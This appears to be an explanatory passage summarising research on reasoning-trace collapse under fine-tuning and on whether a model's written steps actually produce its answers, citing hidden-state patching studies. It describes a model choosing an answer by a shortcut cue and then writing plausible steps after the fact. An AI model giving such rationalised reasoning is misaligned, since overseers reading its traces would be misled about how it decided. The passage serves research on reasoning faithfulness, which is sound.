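A reasoning model normally writes its steps, called a reasoning trace, between special markers before it answers. Fine-tuning on data without such steps can make it stop writing them. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on chemistry questions with LoRA and counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty, and separate from the answer. In their paper, "collapse" means that valid traces disappear, whether or not the answers become constant.

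For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of valid traces on chemistry questions fell to 0% while accuracy kept rising, reaching 50% to 57%. Llama-R1-8B ended with no valid traces when the training examples had no reasoning markers, but kept 71% when the examples contained an empty pair of them.

The chemistry result needs careful interpretation because the training answers include an explanation before the final answer. A model with no valid traces may have moved its reasoning outside the markers and into the explanation. Bare Yes or No labels contain no explanation, so the loss of reasoning could be more complete when a model is trained on them.

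The effect also spread to grade-school mathematics, which was not in the training data. Qwen3-8B still wrote valid traces for 60% of these questions and answered 98% of those correctly, but its overall accuracy was 80%, which implies about 53% on the rest. The missing traces may not explain the whole gap, since the model may have skipped them on harder questions. The overall score alone would not have shown that the model had stopped writing valid traces for 40% of the questions.

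One remedy that takes little effort is to leave the empty reasoning section out of the loss, so that training doesn't reward the model for writing nothing. This preserved many more traces in most models. Training on traces written by GPT-5-mini worked even better for Llama-R1-8B, where nearly 100% of traces were valid, but for Olmo-3-7B only 22% were valid on the mathematics questions. A developer using either remedy would still need to check the traces afterwards.

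### Valid steps may not produce the answer

A model's written steps may have had no influence on its answer, even if every step is valid and the answer is correct. For example, a model could settle on Yes because of the order rule, then write steps that a solver would accept, such as "A causes B, B causes C, so A causes C", before answering Yes. Twist and colleagues note that, in a small audit, the traces that survived fine-tuning were about as correct as before, but that this does not establish that the traces contributed to the answers.

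Recent patching experiments show that a model's hidden states can contain useful information that its written conclusion does not reflect. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), researchers copied hidden states from a run with written steps into a run on the same question that asked only for the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same method and notes that a copied state can recover the correct answer even when the written steps it came from ended in a wrong one.

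The most informative items are those where a known cue and the correct steps give different answers. For example, on a fully reversed chain, the order rule often gives Yes where the arrows give No. If a model writes valid steps that lead to No and then answers Yes, the steps did not determine its answer. If it answers No, that is reasonable evidence that it used the steps on that item. Changing one of the steps, as described above, would test this directly.
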